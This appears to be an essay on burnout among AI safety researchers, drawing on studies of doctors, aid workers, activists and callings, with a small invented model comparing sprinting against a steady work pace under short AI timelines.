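A 2026 case shows how demands can grow without anyone imposing them. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Ye regularly watched people work, attended meetings and did more than 40 interviews. According to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier*, the company offered everyone subscriptions to AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

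In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, Ye described how work had intensified. People took on tasks that used to be someone else's or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so natural pauses disappeared. They also kept several AI processes running while doing something else. Rumage (2026) adds in *Feeling Burned Out at Work?* that designers and product managers began writing code, and software engineers then had to spend time helping them with it.

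At first the extra work felt exciting. Ye found that people talked about momentum when they described using the tools, but said they were busier and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. Colleagues and managers could also come to expect the higher output, which would push people to do even more.

Control over one's work is usually a resource, but it did not protect these employees, because they used it to take on more work. The opportunity-cost account offers one explanation. If an AI tool lets a researcher get twice as much done in an evening hour, an hour of rest means giving up twice as much work. The tool also makes it so easy to start working that tiredness is less likely to stop the researcher.

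The study is still in progress and covers a single company. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how much AI changed people's hours or burnout. Larger datasets suggest a similar pattern. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes an analysis of 9,140 office workers by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for tracking work. AI users' working days spanned 8.4 to 9.1 hours on average, compared with 7.6 for non-users. Heavy users worked for about 38 minutes at a time without interruption, compared with about 48 for light users.

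People who already work long hours may be more inclined to use AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that each extra ten hours of work a week was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of using it, and that more motivated workers also used it more. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this selection problem by comparing occupations with different exposure to AI instead of comparing users with non-users. In time diaries from 2004 to 2023, greater exposure was associated with longer hours and less leisure, especially where competition left workers with little bargaining power.

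Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025), in *From Gains to Strains*, surveyed 442 software developers and concluded that adopting AI increases burnout by raising job demands. Developers who reported higher demands also reported more burnout (a standardised coefficient of 0.40), and those who reported more control and training reported less (−0.36). But the main analysis didn't compare developers who used AI with those who didn't. The workload questions asked about work in general, including whether people had more than they could do well. One of the four burnout questions also asked how manageable their workload was, so some of the link between demands and burnout came from asking about workload in both measures.

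## Burnout among doctors, aid workers, activists and other mission-driven workers

A sense of mission could protect people from bad working conditions by making the effort feel worthwhile, or harm them by leading them to put up with conditions that others would refuse. The expected value of control allows for both. In the earlier example, with a felt reward (R) of 10, control efficacy (k) of 0.8 and an effort cost (c) of 8, the best effort was 0.5 and its net value was 2. Suppose a sense of mission raises R to 15. The work becomes more worthwhile, as the best effort rises to 0.75 and its net value to 4.5, but also more tiring, as the cost of that effort rises from 2 to 4.5.

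The danger is that efficacy falls and people don't slow down. If k drops to 0.2 and both people work as hard as before, the net value of working is −1 for the ordinary worker and −2.25 for the devoted one. These numbers are invented, but researchers have studied devoted work under strain among doctors, aid workers and activists.

### Doctors who still love medicine

The best figures come from American doctors, whom researchers at the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and other institutions have surveyed about every three years since 2011. *Changes in Burnout and Satisfaction With Work-Life Integration in Physicians* (Shanafelt, West and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,643 doctors who answered between October 2023 and March 2024. The series uses a broad definition, counting a doctor as having a symptom of burnout if they score high on either exhaustion or depersonalisation.

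| Survey year | Doctors with at least one symptom of burnout |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 45.5% |
| 2014 | 54.4% |
| 2017 | 43.9% |
| 2020 | 38.2% |
| 2021 | 62.8% |
| 2023 | 45.2% |

Doctors' burnout rate rose by almost 25 percentage points between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, then fell by more than 17. The pandemic greatly changed their working conditions, but their sense of mission is unlikely to have changed that much. In Stanford University's *Burnout persists for nearly half of U.S. physicians, study finds* (2025), the lead researcher, Tait Shanafelt, says many doctors "still love what they do" but can't keep doing it at the current pace. He blames paperwork, regulation and the growing number of online messages from patients.

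The rate may have fallen further since then. The American Medical Association's *Physician burnout rate continues to decline, falling to nearly 42%* gives rates of 48.2% for 2023, 43.2% for 2024 and 41.9% for 2025. These figures come from health systems that chose to take part, so they don't extend the Mayo and Stanford series.

In the 2023 survey, American doctors' odds of burnout were 1.82 times those of other American workers, after adjustment for differences such as age and working hours. If 45.2% of doctors have symptoms, this ratio implies that about 31% of comparable workers do, which would make doctors about 45% more likely to have burnout. Stanford confused odds with probability when it announced that doctors were 82.3% more likely to have burnout.

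Long hours explain only part of doctors' higher rate of burnout. *Sex-Specific Risks of Occupational Distress in Physicians Compared With the General Population* (Shanafelt, Dyrbye and colleagues, 2025) pooled five surveys covering 25,248 doctors and 20,283 other workers. Doctors had 1.63 times the odds of burnout even after adjusting for hours, age, sex and relationship status. According to the paper, nobody has documented a higher risk of depression among doctors. If so, doctors' extra distress is mostly about work, which is a reason to treat burnout and depression as different conditions.

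Doctors seem to burn out despite being slightly more resilient than other workers. In *Resilience and Burnout Among Physicians and the General US Working Population*, West, Dyrbye and colleagues (2020) measured resilience with two questions from the 2017 survey, about adapting to change and bouncing back from hardship. Doctors averaged 6.49 out of 8 and other workers 6.25. More resilient doctors were less likely to have symptoms of burnout, but 29% of the 1,350 with a perfect score still had them, compared with 82% of the 60 who scored 3 or less. Emergency doctors were among the most resilient specialists but had the highest odds of burnout.

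Only 18% of the doctors who received the 2017 survey completed it. The researchers offered $20 to a random sample of those who had not replied, and found no significant difference in burnout between this group and the original respondents. A more serious problem is that exhausted people may rate their own resilience lower, so the survey can't show how much resilience protects against burnout.

Like AI safety researchers, doctors train for a long time and believe their work matters. But doctors usually have secure careers, and many see patients recover within days or weeks, while an alignment researcher may never learn whether a technique prevented any harm. We therefore can't infer the burnout rate in AI safety from the rate among doctors. The doctors' rate does show that people can burn out in a badly run job even if they love the work, are resilient and see good results.

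### Aid workers before and after deployment

Studies of aid workers are much smaller, but one surveyed people both before and after their assignments. *Psychological Distress, Depression, Anxiety, and Burnout among International Humanitarian Aid Workers* (Lopes Cardozo, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) recruited 212 people through 19 organisations before they left on assignments of three to twelve months. About 170 answered again on their return, and 154 did so three to six months later.

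In one group of aid workers, symptoms of depression rose from 10.4% before deployment to 19.5% afterwards, and were still at 20.1% at the last survey. *The occurrence of and factors associated with mental ill-health* (Cameron, McCauley and colleagues, 2024), a review of nine studies of aid workers, lists burnout rates for the same people of 8.5%, 20.7% and 19.1%. Those figures almost certainly count high exhaustion alone, because only five people met all three criteria for burnout before deployment, and the same number did months afterwards. Deployment therefore left many people exhausted for months, but few with full burnout. Depersonalisation also rose during deployment but did not clearly stay high.

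The study had no comparison group of similar people who stayed at home, and about a quarter of participants dropped out. Still, a rise this large within a year is better evidence that the work caused harm than a one-time survey of aid workers would be.

Ordinary problems at work seem to have played a large part. The researchers added up chronic stressors such as excessive workload, conflict with colleagues, poor housing and lack of recognition into a score. Each extra point raised the odds of high exhaustion by 11%, so someone ten points higher would have about 2.8 times the odds. The evidence on trauma was less clear. The odds of high exhaustion were about four times as high for people who had lived through at least five traumatic events as for those who had lived through none, but the estimate was very imprecise and the overall test for trauma was not statistically significant. *Psychosocial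 model of burnout among humanitarian aid workers in Bangladesh*, a survey of 111 people, suggests that danger and workplace stress contribute to burnout by separate routes.

Lopes Cardozo's team also measured motivation, the study's closest measure of a sense of mission. More motivated people were less likely to feel that they had accomplished little. They were also less exhausted immediately after deployment, but motivation did not predict exhaustion well enough to enter the final model. This fits the idea that a mission protects people's belief in their work more than their energy, although people may also stay motivated because they feel they are achieving a lot.

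Aid workers who thought more highly of their organisation were more anxious. The researchers suggest that these people may blame themselves when things go wrong, but they tested so many links that the one between regard for the organisation and anxiety may be due to chance. If it is real, the same could happen to a junior researcher at a lab they admire.

Cameron's team pooled four studies and estimated that 25.6% of aid workers had burnout. That is lower than the rate for doctors, but the two figures are based on different criteria for burnout, and about 78% of the aid workers in the pool came from one organisation based in Geneva.

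The aid workers had an average age of 34, most had a university degree, and they worked on contracts of a few months, much like many newcomers to AI safety. But most AI safety jobs involve nothing like gunfire, kidnapping or the murder of colleagues. The closest equivalent is probably reading violent or abusive material for hours while testing what a model will produce. The findings about workload, conflict and recognition are more likely to apply to research, because those problems can arise in any workplace.

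### Activists and the culture of martyrdom

Research on activists consists mostly of interviews, many of them by the education scholar Paul Gorski and his colleagues. In this research, activist burnout means that the stress of activism has forced someone to scale back or stop. Because this definition already includes cutting back, the studies cannot show whether burnout leads activists to quit.

Cher Chen and Gorski interviewed 22 activists for *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015). According to George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016), 77% blamed burnout for an illness. One reported having pneumonia twice, and two thought the stress had contributed to their cancer. These beliefs show how much the activists felt their work had harmed them, but they don't establish what caused the illnesses.

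One interviewee described a "culture of martyrdom", in which self-care looks like a betrayal of the cause. Gorski, Lopresti-Goodman and Rising heard similar accounts from 17 paid and volunteer animal rights activists for *"Nobody's paying me to cry"* (2019). Simpson's *Study Shows Racism and Sexism Contribute to Animal Activist "Burnout"* (2019) reports that colleagues called exhausted activists weak, saying the animals' suffering came first. Refinery29 (2022) quotes an organiser who illustrates this self-neglect by suggesting that people ask activists how long they can put off going to the toilet.

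Guilt makes burnout harder to discuss. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes activists in education who felt guilty about resting and even about mentioning burnout. Nah's *Navigating mental and emotional wellbeing in risky forms of human rights activism* found that some leaders hid their fears because they worried that admitting them would demobilise the movement. The activists in that study also said that the work gave them a sense of well-being.

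Activists also blamed their burnout on how people in their own movements treated them. Eight of the 13 women in the animal rights study attributed their burnout partly to sexism in the movement, such as men taking credit for their ideas. All five activists of colour attributed theirs partly to racism. *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements* (Gorski and Erakat, 2019) draws on earlier interviews with 22 activists of colour, who described white colleagues undermining their work or refusing to act when it mattered. They were among 30 racial justice activists interviewed, many of whom said that conflict within the movement was the main cause of their burnout. They had expected hostile opponents and overwork, but not the same judgement and rivalry among allies.

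The interviewers chose people because they had burned out, so the studies can't show how common burnout is among activists or that infighting causes it. Activists who haven't burned out may have seen just as many quarrels, but nobody interviewed them for comparison. A betrayal by a friend is also more memorable than years of late nights, so people may overestimate how much it contributed to their burnout. The interviews are more useful for suggesting causes that a questionnaire about workload would miss.

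Of these groups, climate activists probably have the beliefs closest to those of AI safety researchers. Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka (2025), in *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, interviewed five activists who had needed to stop or cut back sharply. All five felt that a catastrophe was under way and that they had no real choice but to act. Several kept asking why so few others were helping. One concluded that, with only 20 people in the group, the workload would never shrink. AI safety is also a small field, and its researchers could easily reason the same way.

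Five people are too few to show how climate activists in general feel, and their lives differed from a researcher's. Some had been arrested repeatedly or had lived in protest camps, and much of the work was unpaid. Lord and colleagues repeat an estimate that burnout affects 50–60% of activists, but the interview studies here can't support or refute it.

AI safety seems more likely to share the culture that activists describe than their clashes with the police. Greenberg described guilt and competitive overwork among people in high-impact careers. Researchers would face less open infighting in a well-managed company than in a volunteer group, but they may still argue bitterly about whether each other's work makes catastrophe more likely.

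### Callings and low pay

Zookeepers are an unusually clear example of people who see their work as a calling, that is, as a moral duty or the work they were meant to do. Most earn little and have few chances of promotion. Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers for *The call of the wild*, then surveyed others at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Those with a stronger calling found more meaning in their work, identified more closely with their occupation, and were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

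Zookeepers with a calling also held their employers to a higher standard. Thompson told BYU, the university where he then worked, that such people may feel "moral outrage" when they disagree with managers. A zookeeper might work unpaid hours for the animals and still oppose a decision that harms the animals.

Zookeepers with a stronger calling also earned less. Thompson suggested that managers may pay them less knowing that they won't quit. That would be exploitation, but the survey can't show that it happened. People with a strong calling may choose lower-paid posts, and low-paid workers may come to see their work as a calling in order to explain to themselves why they stay.

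Experiments make the darker explanation more plausible. In 2020 Kim, Campbell and colleagues reported a series of studies in which people judged how acceptable it was to treat workers badly, for example by asking them to do extra work without pay. Participants found this more legitimate when the worker was passionate about the job, partly because they assumed the worker would have volunteered anyway. This suggests that managers can exploit devoted staff without meaning to, but the judgements were mostly about imagined workers, so they don't show how often real managers act this way.

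On average, callings seem to do more good than harm. Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues (2023) combined 201 studies in *Calling and the Good Life* and found that people with stronger callings tended to do better at work and in life as a whole. The links were stronger for meaning than for pleasure. Callings centred on duty to others were more closely linked to meaning, and less closely to enjoyment, than callings centred on personal fulfilment. Many people work on AI safety out of duty, so they may find the work deeply meaningful without much enjoying it.

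Even if the average is positive, very strong callings could still be harmful. Dobrow and colleagues suggest that a very strong calling can become addictive or set a moral standard that nobody could meet. They cite research by Clinton, Conway and Sturges in which people with intense callings had more trouble detaching from work in the evening, then slept worse and had less energy the next morning. Most surveys reach people who are still in the job, so they usually miss anyone whose calling led to collapse and resignation, which makes callings look safer than they are.

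Unlike zookeeping, AI safety work pays well at the best-funded organisations. Researchers there are more likely to sacrifice evenings, holidays and other careers than income. Independent researchers on short grants may sacrifice income as well.

### Two kinds of passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand has tried to explain why devotion helps some people and harms others. In 2003 he and his colleagues proposed a distinction between harmonious passion, in which people freely choose an activity and can fit it in with the rest of their lives, and obsessive passion, in which they feel compelled to do it. The compulsion often comes from self-esteem that depends on success or a need for other people's approval.

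Two researchers can both love their work and put in 50 hours a week, yet only one of them recovers from it. The researcher with a harmonious passion leaves at six to see friends and enjoys the evening. The other, whose passion is obsessive, leaves at the same time but spends dinner thinking about the experiment and feeling guilty for not running it.

Vallerand's team tested the idea on nurses, whose work also attracts people with a sense of mission. In a 2010 study, they followed 258 nurses in Quebec for six months. Harmonious passion predicted more satisfaction with work, which in turn predicted less burnout. Obsessive passion predicted more conflict between work and the rest of life, which in turn predicted more burnout.

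The researchers did not assign anyone a type of passion, so burnout may have come first. A nurse who is already burning out may begin to feel trapped by a job she once enjoyed. The result is also somewhat unsurprising because the questionnaire measures obsessive passion partly by asking whether people struggle to control their urge to do the activity, which is close to asking whether they have trouble switching off. The distinction is still useful because it separates caring about the work from being unable to stop. It may be the easiest lesson from nurses and doctors to apply to AI safety researchers, since it depends on how people relate to their work rather than on patients or hospitals.

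One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that no amount of work ever felt like enough, which sounds obsessive. A manager who praises that person for staying late rewards the compulsion. Praising a sound decision, including one to drop a failing project, would at least not tie approval to hours worked.

### Moral injury

Some distress at work comes from what people have to do rather than how much they have to do. Moral injury is lasting distress from taking part in, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's values. The idea comes from work with soldiers. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, stressed betrayal by someone in authority when the stakes are high. Later researchers, led by Brett Litz, also counted people's own actions and acts they only witnessed.

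In 2018 two doctors, Simon Talbot and Wendy Dean, argued that American doctors are suffering from moral injury rather than burnout. They said doctors know what their patients need, but insurers, record-keeping systems and hospital finances often prevent them from providing it. In their view, calling this burnout suggests that the doctor has run out of strength, and encourages hospitals to offer yoga instead of changing their rules.

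The argument is persuasive in the case of a doctor who must send someone home without treatment, but the concept of burnout is still needed, because night shifts can exhaust a doctor even at a hospital that does everything right. Each condition may also lead to the other, and cynicism could be a way of coping with repeated moral compromise. Telling them apart matters mainly because they call for different responses. A two-week holiday may relieve exhaustion, but it won't change the rules that keep a doctor from treating patients.

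AI companies can put safety researchers in a similar position. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not call this moral injury, and leaving may have spared him some of it. The risk seems greater for researchers who stay and have to help release a model they believe is unsafe. Others may come to believe that their safety work mainly helps a company sell its models.

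Safety researchers disagree about which risks are acceptable, and losing an argument about a release date is not a moral injury. Someone who treats every compromise as a betrayal will probably be unhappy in any large organisation. No good study has measured moral injury in AI safety, so nobody knows how common it is. It is presumably rarer in independent research groups, which do not release frontier models.

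Shay's emphasis on betrayal also helps to explain why activists found infighting so painful. Racial justice activists expect racism from opponents, but meeting it in an organisation that exists to fight racism both distresses them and threatens their belief in the organisation. Safety researchers may likewise be hurt more by a reckless decision from an employer with a safety mission than by the same decision from a company that never claimed to have one.

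### Quitting and mistakes

Burnout matters to employers partly because it may lead people to quit or make them careless. The largest review, by Hodkinson and colleagues in 2022, combined 170 studies of about 239,000 doctors and found that those with burnout had 3.1 times the odds of intending to leave their jobs. If 20% of doctors without burnout intended to leave, about 44% of those with burnout would.

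Studies have linked burnout to actual departures as well as to intentions to leave. Hamidi and colleagues (2018) found that Stanford doctors who reported burnout in 2013 were more than twice as likely as their colleagues to have left within two years. In the survey of 26,000 other healthcare staff, people with burnout were also more likely to cut their hours. However, bad conditions could have caused both the burnout and the departures, so curing the burnout alone might not have kept these people from leaving.

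The link with mistakes is less certain. Hodkinson's team found that doctors with burnout had about twice the odds of being involved in a patient safety incident. But many of the original studies asked doctors to report their own errors, and exhausted people may judge themselves harshly. An earlier review by Panagioti and colleagues (2018) found a clearer link when doctors reported the incidents themselves than when hospitals recorded them. The distress of making a serious mistake can also contribute to burnout.

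The finding about quitting probably applies to AI safety, at least in direction. Experienced researchers can often move to better-paid work on making AI more capable, so leaving may be easier for them than for doctors. A newcomer with no other offer may stay despite burnout. The figure for errors is not a reliable guide to AI safety, because the mistakes are so different. A wrong dose often shows up quickly in a patient, whereas a flawed safety evaluation may look like a sound one for months. Any effect of burnout on research is therefore harder to detect and potentially more harmful.

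### Which findings carry over to alignment research

A finding should apply to alignment researchers when its likely cause is also present in their work. Heavy workloads, lack of recognition and unpleasant colleagues can occur in any office, so the findings about them probably apply. The finding that devotion doesn't make up for poor working conditions probably applies too, since it holds for groups as different as surgeons and animal rights volunteers. Findings about physical danger, grieving families and hospital bureaucracy mostly don't apply. Neither do the burnout rates, because they depend too much on the questionnaire and cut-off used.

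Alignment researchers rarely see whether they have succeeded, and the largest unknown is how much this matters for burnout. A doctor whose patient recovers has reason to believe the day was worthwhile, and an aid worker can count the people who received clean water. Alignment researchers can see a paper accepted or a model behave better on a test, but they may doubt that either makes a catastrophe less likely. One conjecture is that low efficacy combined with continued effort leads to burnout. If so, alignment researchers should be at greater risk than equally overworked doctors.

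The surveys of doctors can't test this because they measure exhaustion and depersonalisation but not the sense of accomplishment. Alignment researchers could easily look healthier than doctors on the first two and much worse on the third. Anyone who surveys them should therefore use all three scales, and ask separately whether researchers think their project is going well and whether they think it will make AI safer.

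## Why AI safety work is hard to pace

People in AI safety attribute their strain to the stakes, doubt about whether their work will help, the field's social life, confidentiality and praise for long hours. These accounts come from researchers describing themselves and therapists describing clients. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes, and researchers who cope well may face the same ones.

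### When rest feels unjustified

Someone who thinks their work could help prevent human extinction may find it hard to justify an evening off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, described living with the thought that time spent on board games or holidays is time not spent reducing that risk. She traced part of her guilt to a sense of being special, one of the few people who might make a difference. On reflection, she thought her part was small and that a few extra hours a week would not decide how things went. Activists who see self-care as a betrayal of the cause seem to feel a similar guilt.

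Guilt is hard to give up because it often gets results. Greenberg said that many high achievers push themselves by being harsh on themselves, and that people are afraid to drop a method that has always worked. He suggested trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with someone else, on low-stakes tasks.

The therapists Rodriguez consulted also described clients in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, who stay on alert as if danger were near, check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. After some years, the therapists said, people can end up alternating between working as hard as they can and crashing.

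Greenberg compared the constant checking to the habits of a friend who is afraid of flying. The friend flies regularly, but he studies the weather forecast each time and cancels if it looks doubtful. He therefore never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe if he checks. Likewise, a researcher who reads every post about a new model may never learn that they can ignore the subject for an evening. The comparison is imperfect because flying is safe and AI may not be. But few posts contain anything a researcher could act on, so reading them all increases fear without making anyone safer.

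Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a Berkeley gathering of AI researchers, executives and activists that seemed cheerful on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath. That is one visitor's impression of a few hundred people. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (이, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times story, reports that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave or resigned because of psychological difficulties. People in any demanding job sometimes do the same, so a few cases can't show whether the institute's rate is unusual.

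### Friends, housemates and therapists

In the San Francisco Bay Area, an AI safety researcher can share an office, a house and most of their friends with other people in the field. Some who have lived this way say that people talk about AI safety at lunch, at dinner and at parties. Leaving the office then does little to stop them thinking about work, and people who detach less from work tend to be more exhausted. Living with people who work until midnight can also make taking an evening off seem lazy.

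Living apart from the field has its own risks. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, 2026), a newcomer from a region with little access to AI safety networks describes repeatedly mistaking signs of poor mental health for a lack of discipline. A friend in the field might have recognised the signs, or might have shared the same standards and made the same mistake. Researchers probably need some friends who understand the work and others who have no interest in it.

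Confidentiality can make it harder to get help. Researchers at AI companies sign agreements not to disclose their work, and some study dangerous capabilities that they would not want to describe to anyone. People in the field worry that these researchers can't tell an outside therapist what is troubling them, though it is unclear how often this happens. A therapist can treat insomnia or guilt without hearing the results of an unpublished evaluation, but would struggle to help a researcher decide whether to stay on a project the researcher can't describe.

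A standard therapy method may not suit AI safety researchers, even when they can speak freely. Greenberg said that therapists often ask anxious people to weigh the evidence for and against their fear. This can help someone who thinks a friend dislikes them because of an unanswered text, but not a researcher who has studied the evidence on AI for years and still thinks the danger is real. If researchers stop seeking help from outsiders and confide only in colleagues, the same few people become their workmates, friends and counsellors, which makes it much harder to admit doubts about the work or to leave.

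### Praise for extreme hours

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, describes the AI industry's culture of overwork in Interconnects' *Burning out* (2025). People in the industry talk about "996", which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. Lambert thinks much of this talk is showing off, but that enough of it is true to affect him and his friends. Leading researchers had told the Wall Street Journal that they worked 100-hour weeks by choice. In Lambert's view, the best researchers feel they will fall behind if they stop, and there is always one more experiment to run or paper to read.

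TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. In July 2026 Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, announced she was stepping down because of long-term stress and health problems. *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes her as telling colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up requires. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She did not name the illness, so overwork may not have been the main cause.

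Lambert noticed that as he became more burned out, his writing got worse and he was slower to recognise technical dead ends. He used to row competitively, and he recommends that researchers value rest as athletes do. Greenberg made the same comparison, noting that someone who cared only about winning at the Olympics would still take days off. But Lambert also says that training 20 hours a week alongside full-time study could feel easy because he loved it. Long hours alone may therefore be a poor guide to who is burning out.

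Most of these accounts come from people building AI models rather than making them safe. Safety teams at the same companies presumably work to the same release dates, but a small non-profit may have no such deadlines.

### Is hopelessness the real cause?

The post *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope rather than overwork. People can decide that a project is worth trying because success would matter so much, and still be miserable working on something they expect to fail. The post's main evidence is that many people took weeks or months off and had the same problem when they returned. It recommends spending more time with hopeful people, and either leaving work that is too unlikely to help or choosing work that is enjoyable whether or not it succeeds.

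AI safety researchers have good reasons to feel pessimistic. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

The survey results are evidence against the claim that hopelessness is the usual cause of burnout. Only 29% of Greenberg's respondents reported depression or hopelessness, while 59% reported burnout. Even if everyone in the first group also reported burnout, just over half of the people reporting burnout did not report depression or hopelessness. Some of them may have felt hopeless about AI alone and not ticked an option that also mentioned depression, but there would have to be many such people for the claim to be right.

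The evidence about time off is weaker than it looks. Most of the benefit of a holiday disappears soon after people return to work, so someone whose problem was overwork could also come back from a month away to the same workload and soon feel as bad as before. A better test would be to cut someone's hours for several months without changing the project and see whether they recovered.

Research on other jobs suggests that overwork matters for exhaustion in particular. Workload had one of the strongest links with later exhaustion among the working conditions in Shoman's analysis. Many doctors see patients recover and still burn out, so burnout doesn't require a lack of results.

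Hopelessness is a more promising explanation for cynicism and a sense of getting nothing done. If the conjecture about low efficacy and continued effort is right, someone who has lost hope but still works 60 hours a week could also become exhausted. Hopelessness and overwork may therefore do more harm together than either does alone, and a researcher with both would need help with both.

Low mood can also cause hopelessness. The post suggests asking whether a person feels hopeless about plans unrelated to AI. If so, the hopelessness is probably a symptom of something else. It also suggests that someone who has thought for years that AI safety was unlikely to succeed, but felt fine for most of that time, should look for another cause. Both checks are sensible and quick, though a depressed person may remember the past as gloomier than it was.

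Rodriguez finds it helpful to concentrate on the futures in which her work could matter, and to set aside those in which disaster was unavoidable or there was never any danger. This may keep a low overall chance of success from making the day's work seem pointless, though it doesn't raise that chance.

### Shorter forecasts and the case for sprinting

The best argument for working extremely hard now is that little time may be left. If AI systems will soon do most research themselves, a month of human work in early 2027 could matter far more than a month in 2030, so a researcher who burns out in 2028 would lose little useful working time.

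Forecasts of the time left until advanced AI shortened sharply in late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI progress, that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

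Christiano is worried about the same period. He told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems would control what happens on Earth and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). For the next year, he estimates roughly a 10% chance of a takeover and perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, unless the industry slows down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

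Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to advance more slowly than Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an acceleration above 50%. A safety researcher who trusted Erdil's forecast would plan for a career of ordinary length, while one who trusted Kokotajlo's might plan only as far as 2028.

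Forecasts can change within months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter forecasts in August. Less than three months later, in November, the forecasts shortened sharply after a speed-up that had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. All three updates shortened the forecasts, so researchers can't assume that the next one will give them more time. But anyone who set their working hours by these forecasts would have had to change plans suddenly in November.

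Short timelines also don't necessarily make effort now more valuable. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Taylor, distinguishes how likely a timeline is from how much good a strategy would do if that timeline were correct. If AI advances quickly, the few people who are already prepared may have unusual influence. But slower projects, such as training newcomers or building support for a law, would have less time to produce results.

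*What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* describes people who have put parts of normal life on hold because they see AI as an emergency. *a defence of slowness at the end of the world* argues that believing time is short leads people to make impulsive choices and overlook opportunities that take longer to pay off. In a small example of this, the newcomer who wrote about poor mental health put off writing the account for about six months because timelines seemed short, then decided it could still help people.

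### A simple model of sprinting

The case for sprinting depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a researcher who sprints produces 1.2 units of useful work a month and has a 5% chance each month of burning out and leaving for good. At a steady pace, the same researcher produces 1.0 unit and has a 1% chance of leaving. All four numbers are invented. If s is the chance of staying from one month to the next (0.95 or 0.99), the expected total after T months is:

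expected total = monthly output × (1 − sᵀ) / (1 − s)

| Time | Sprinting | Steady pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 12 months | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| 24 months | 17.0 | 21.4 |

The expected total from working steadily overtakes that from sprinting in the eleventh month. After two years, a sprinter has a 29% chance of still being in the job, compared with 79% for someone working steadily. The sprinter's expected total never exceeds 24 units, while the steady worker's keeps rising towards 100.

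The best two-year plan is to work steadily for 19 months and sprint for the last five, which gives 21.9 units. Sprinting for the first five months and then slowing down gives only 18.9, because someone who leaves early loses more future work. A late sprint makes sense only if the researcher knows when the end will come and has little to contribute afterwards. A conference deadline doesn't meet the second condition, because the researcher will have other papers to write.

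### If people come back, or some months matter more

Sprinting looks better if people who burn out return. If they come back fully recovered after three months, two years of sprinting produces 25.3 units and a steady pace 23.4. With six-month absences, the totals are almost equal, at 22.9 and 22.8, and with longer absences the steady pace produces more. Three months may be enough for someone who is only exhausted, but it is probably too short for clinical burnout, since some of the Dutch patients still did slightly worse on cognitive tests a year and a half later.

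Sprinting also looks better if the next few months matter most. Assuming again that people who leave don't return, six months of sprinting followed by 18 steady months beats two years of steady work only if each of the first six months is worth nearly seven times as much as a later one. Someone could believe that if, for example, they had a brief chance to influence a safety standard that would last for years.

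The case for pacing oneself is stronger if the most important months come last. A person who sprints from the start has a 40% chance of still being in the job after 18 months, compared with 83% for a person who works steadily. A researcher who expects the decisive period to come when AI takes over most research has reason to try to be rested by then.

Forecasts give probabilities instead of a fixed end date, and the model can include them. Let q be the chance each month that human safety research continues to matter. Then:

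expected total = monthly output / (1 − s × q)

Suppose that superintelligence would end the period in which such research matters. If the monthly chance of this is constant, Christiano's one in three chance within a year makes q, the chance that the period continues for another month, about 0.967. The expected total is then about 15 units for sprinting and 23 for the steady pace. Sprinting would do better only if the chance of the period ending were above 16% a month, or about 88% within a year. If the invented numbers are right, the steady pace is therefore better even for people who think superintelligence is fairly likely next year.

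### Which numbers need measuring

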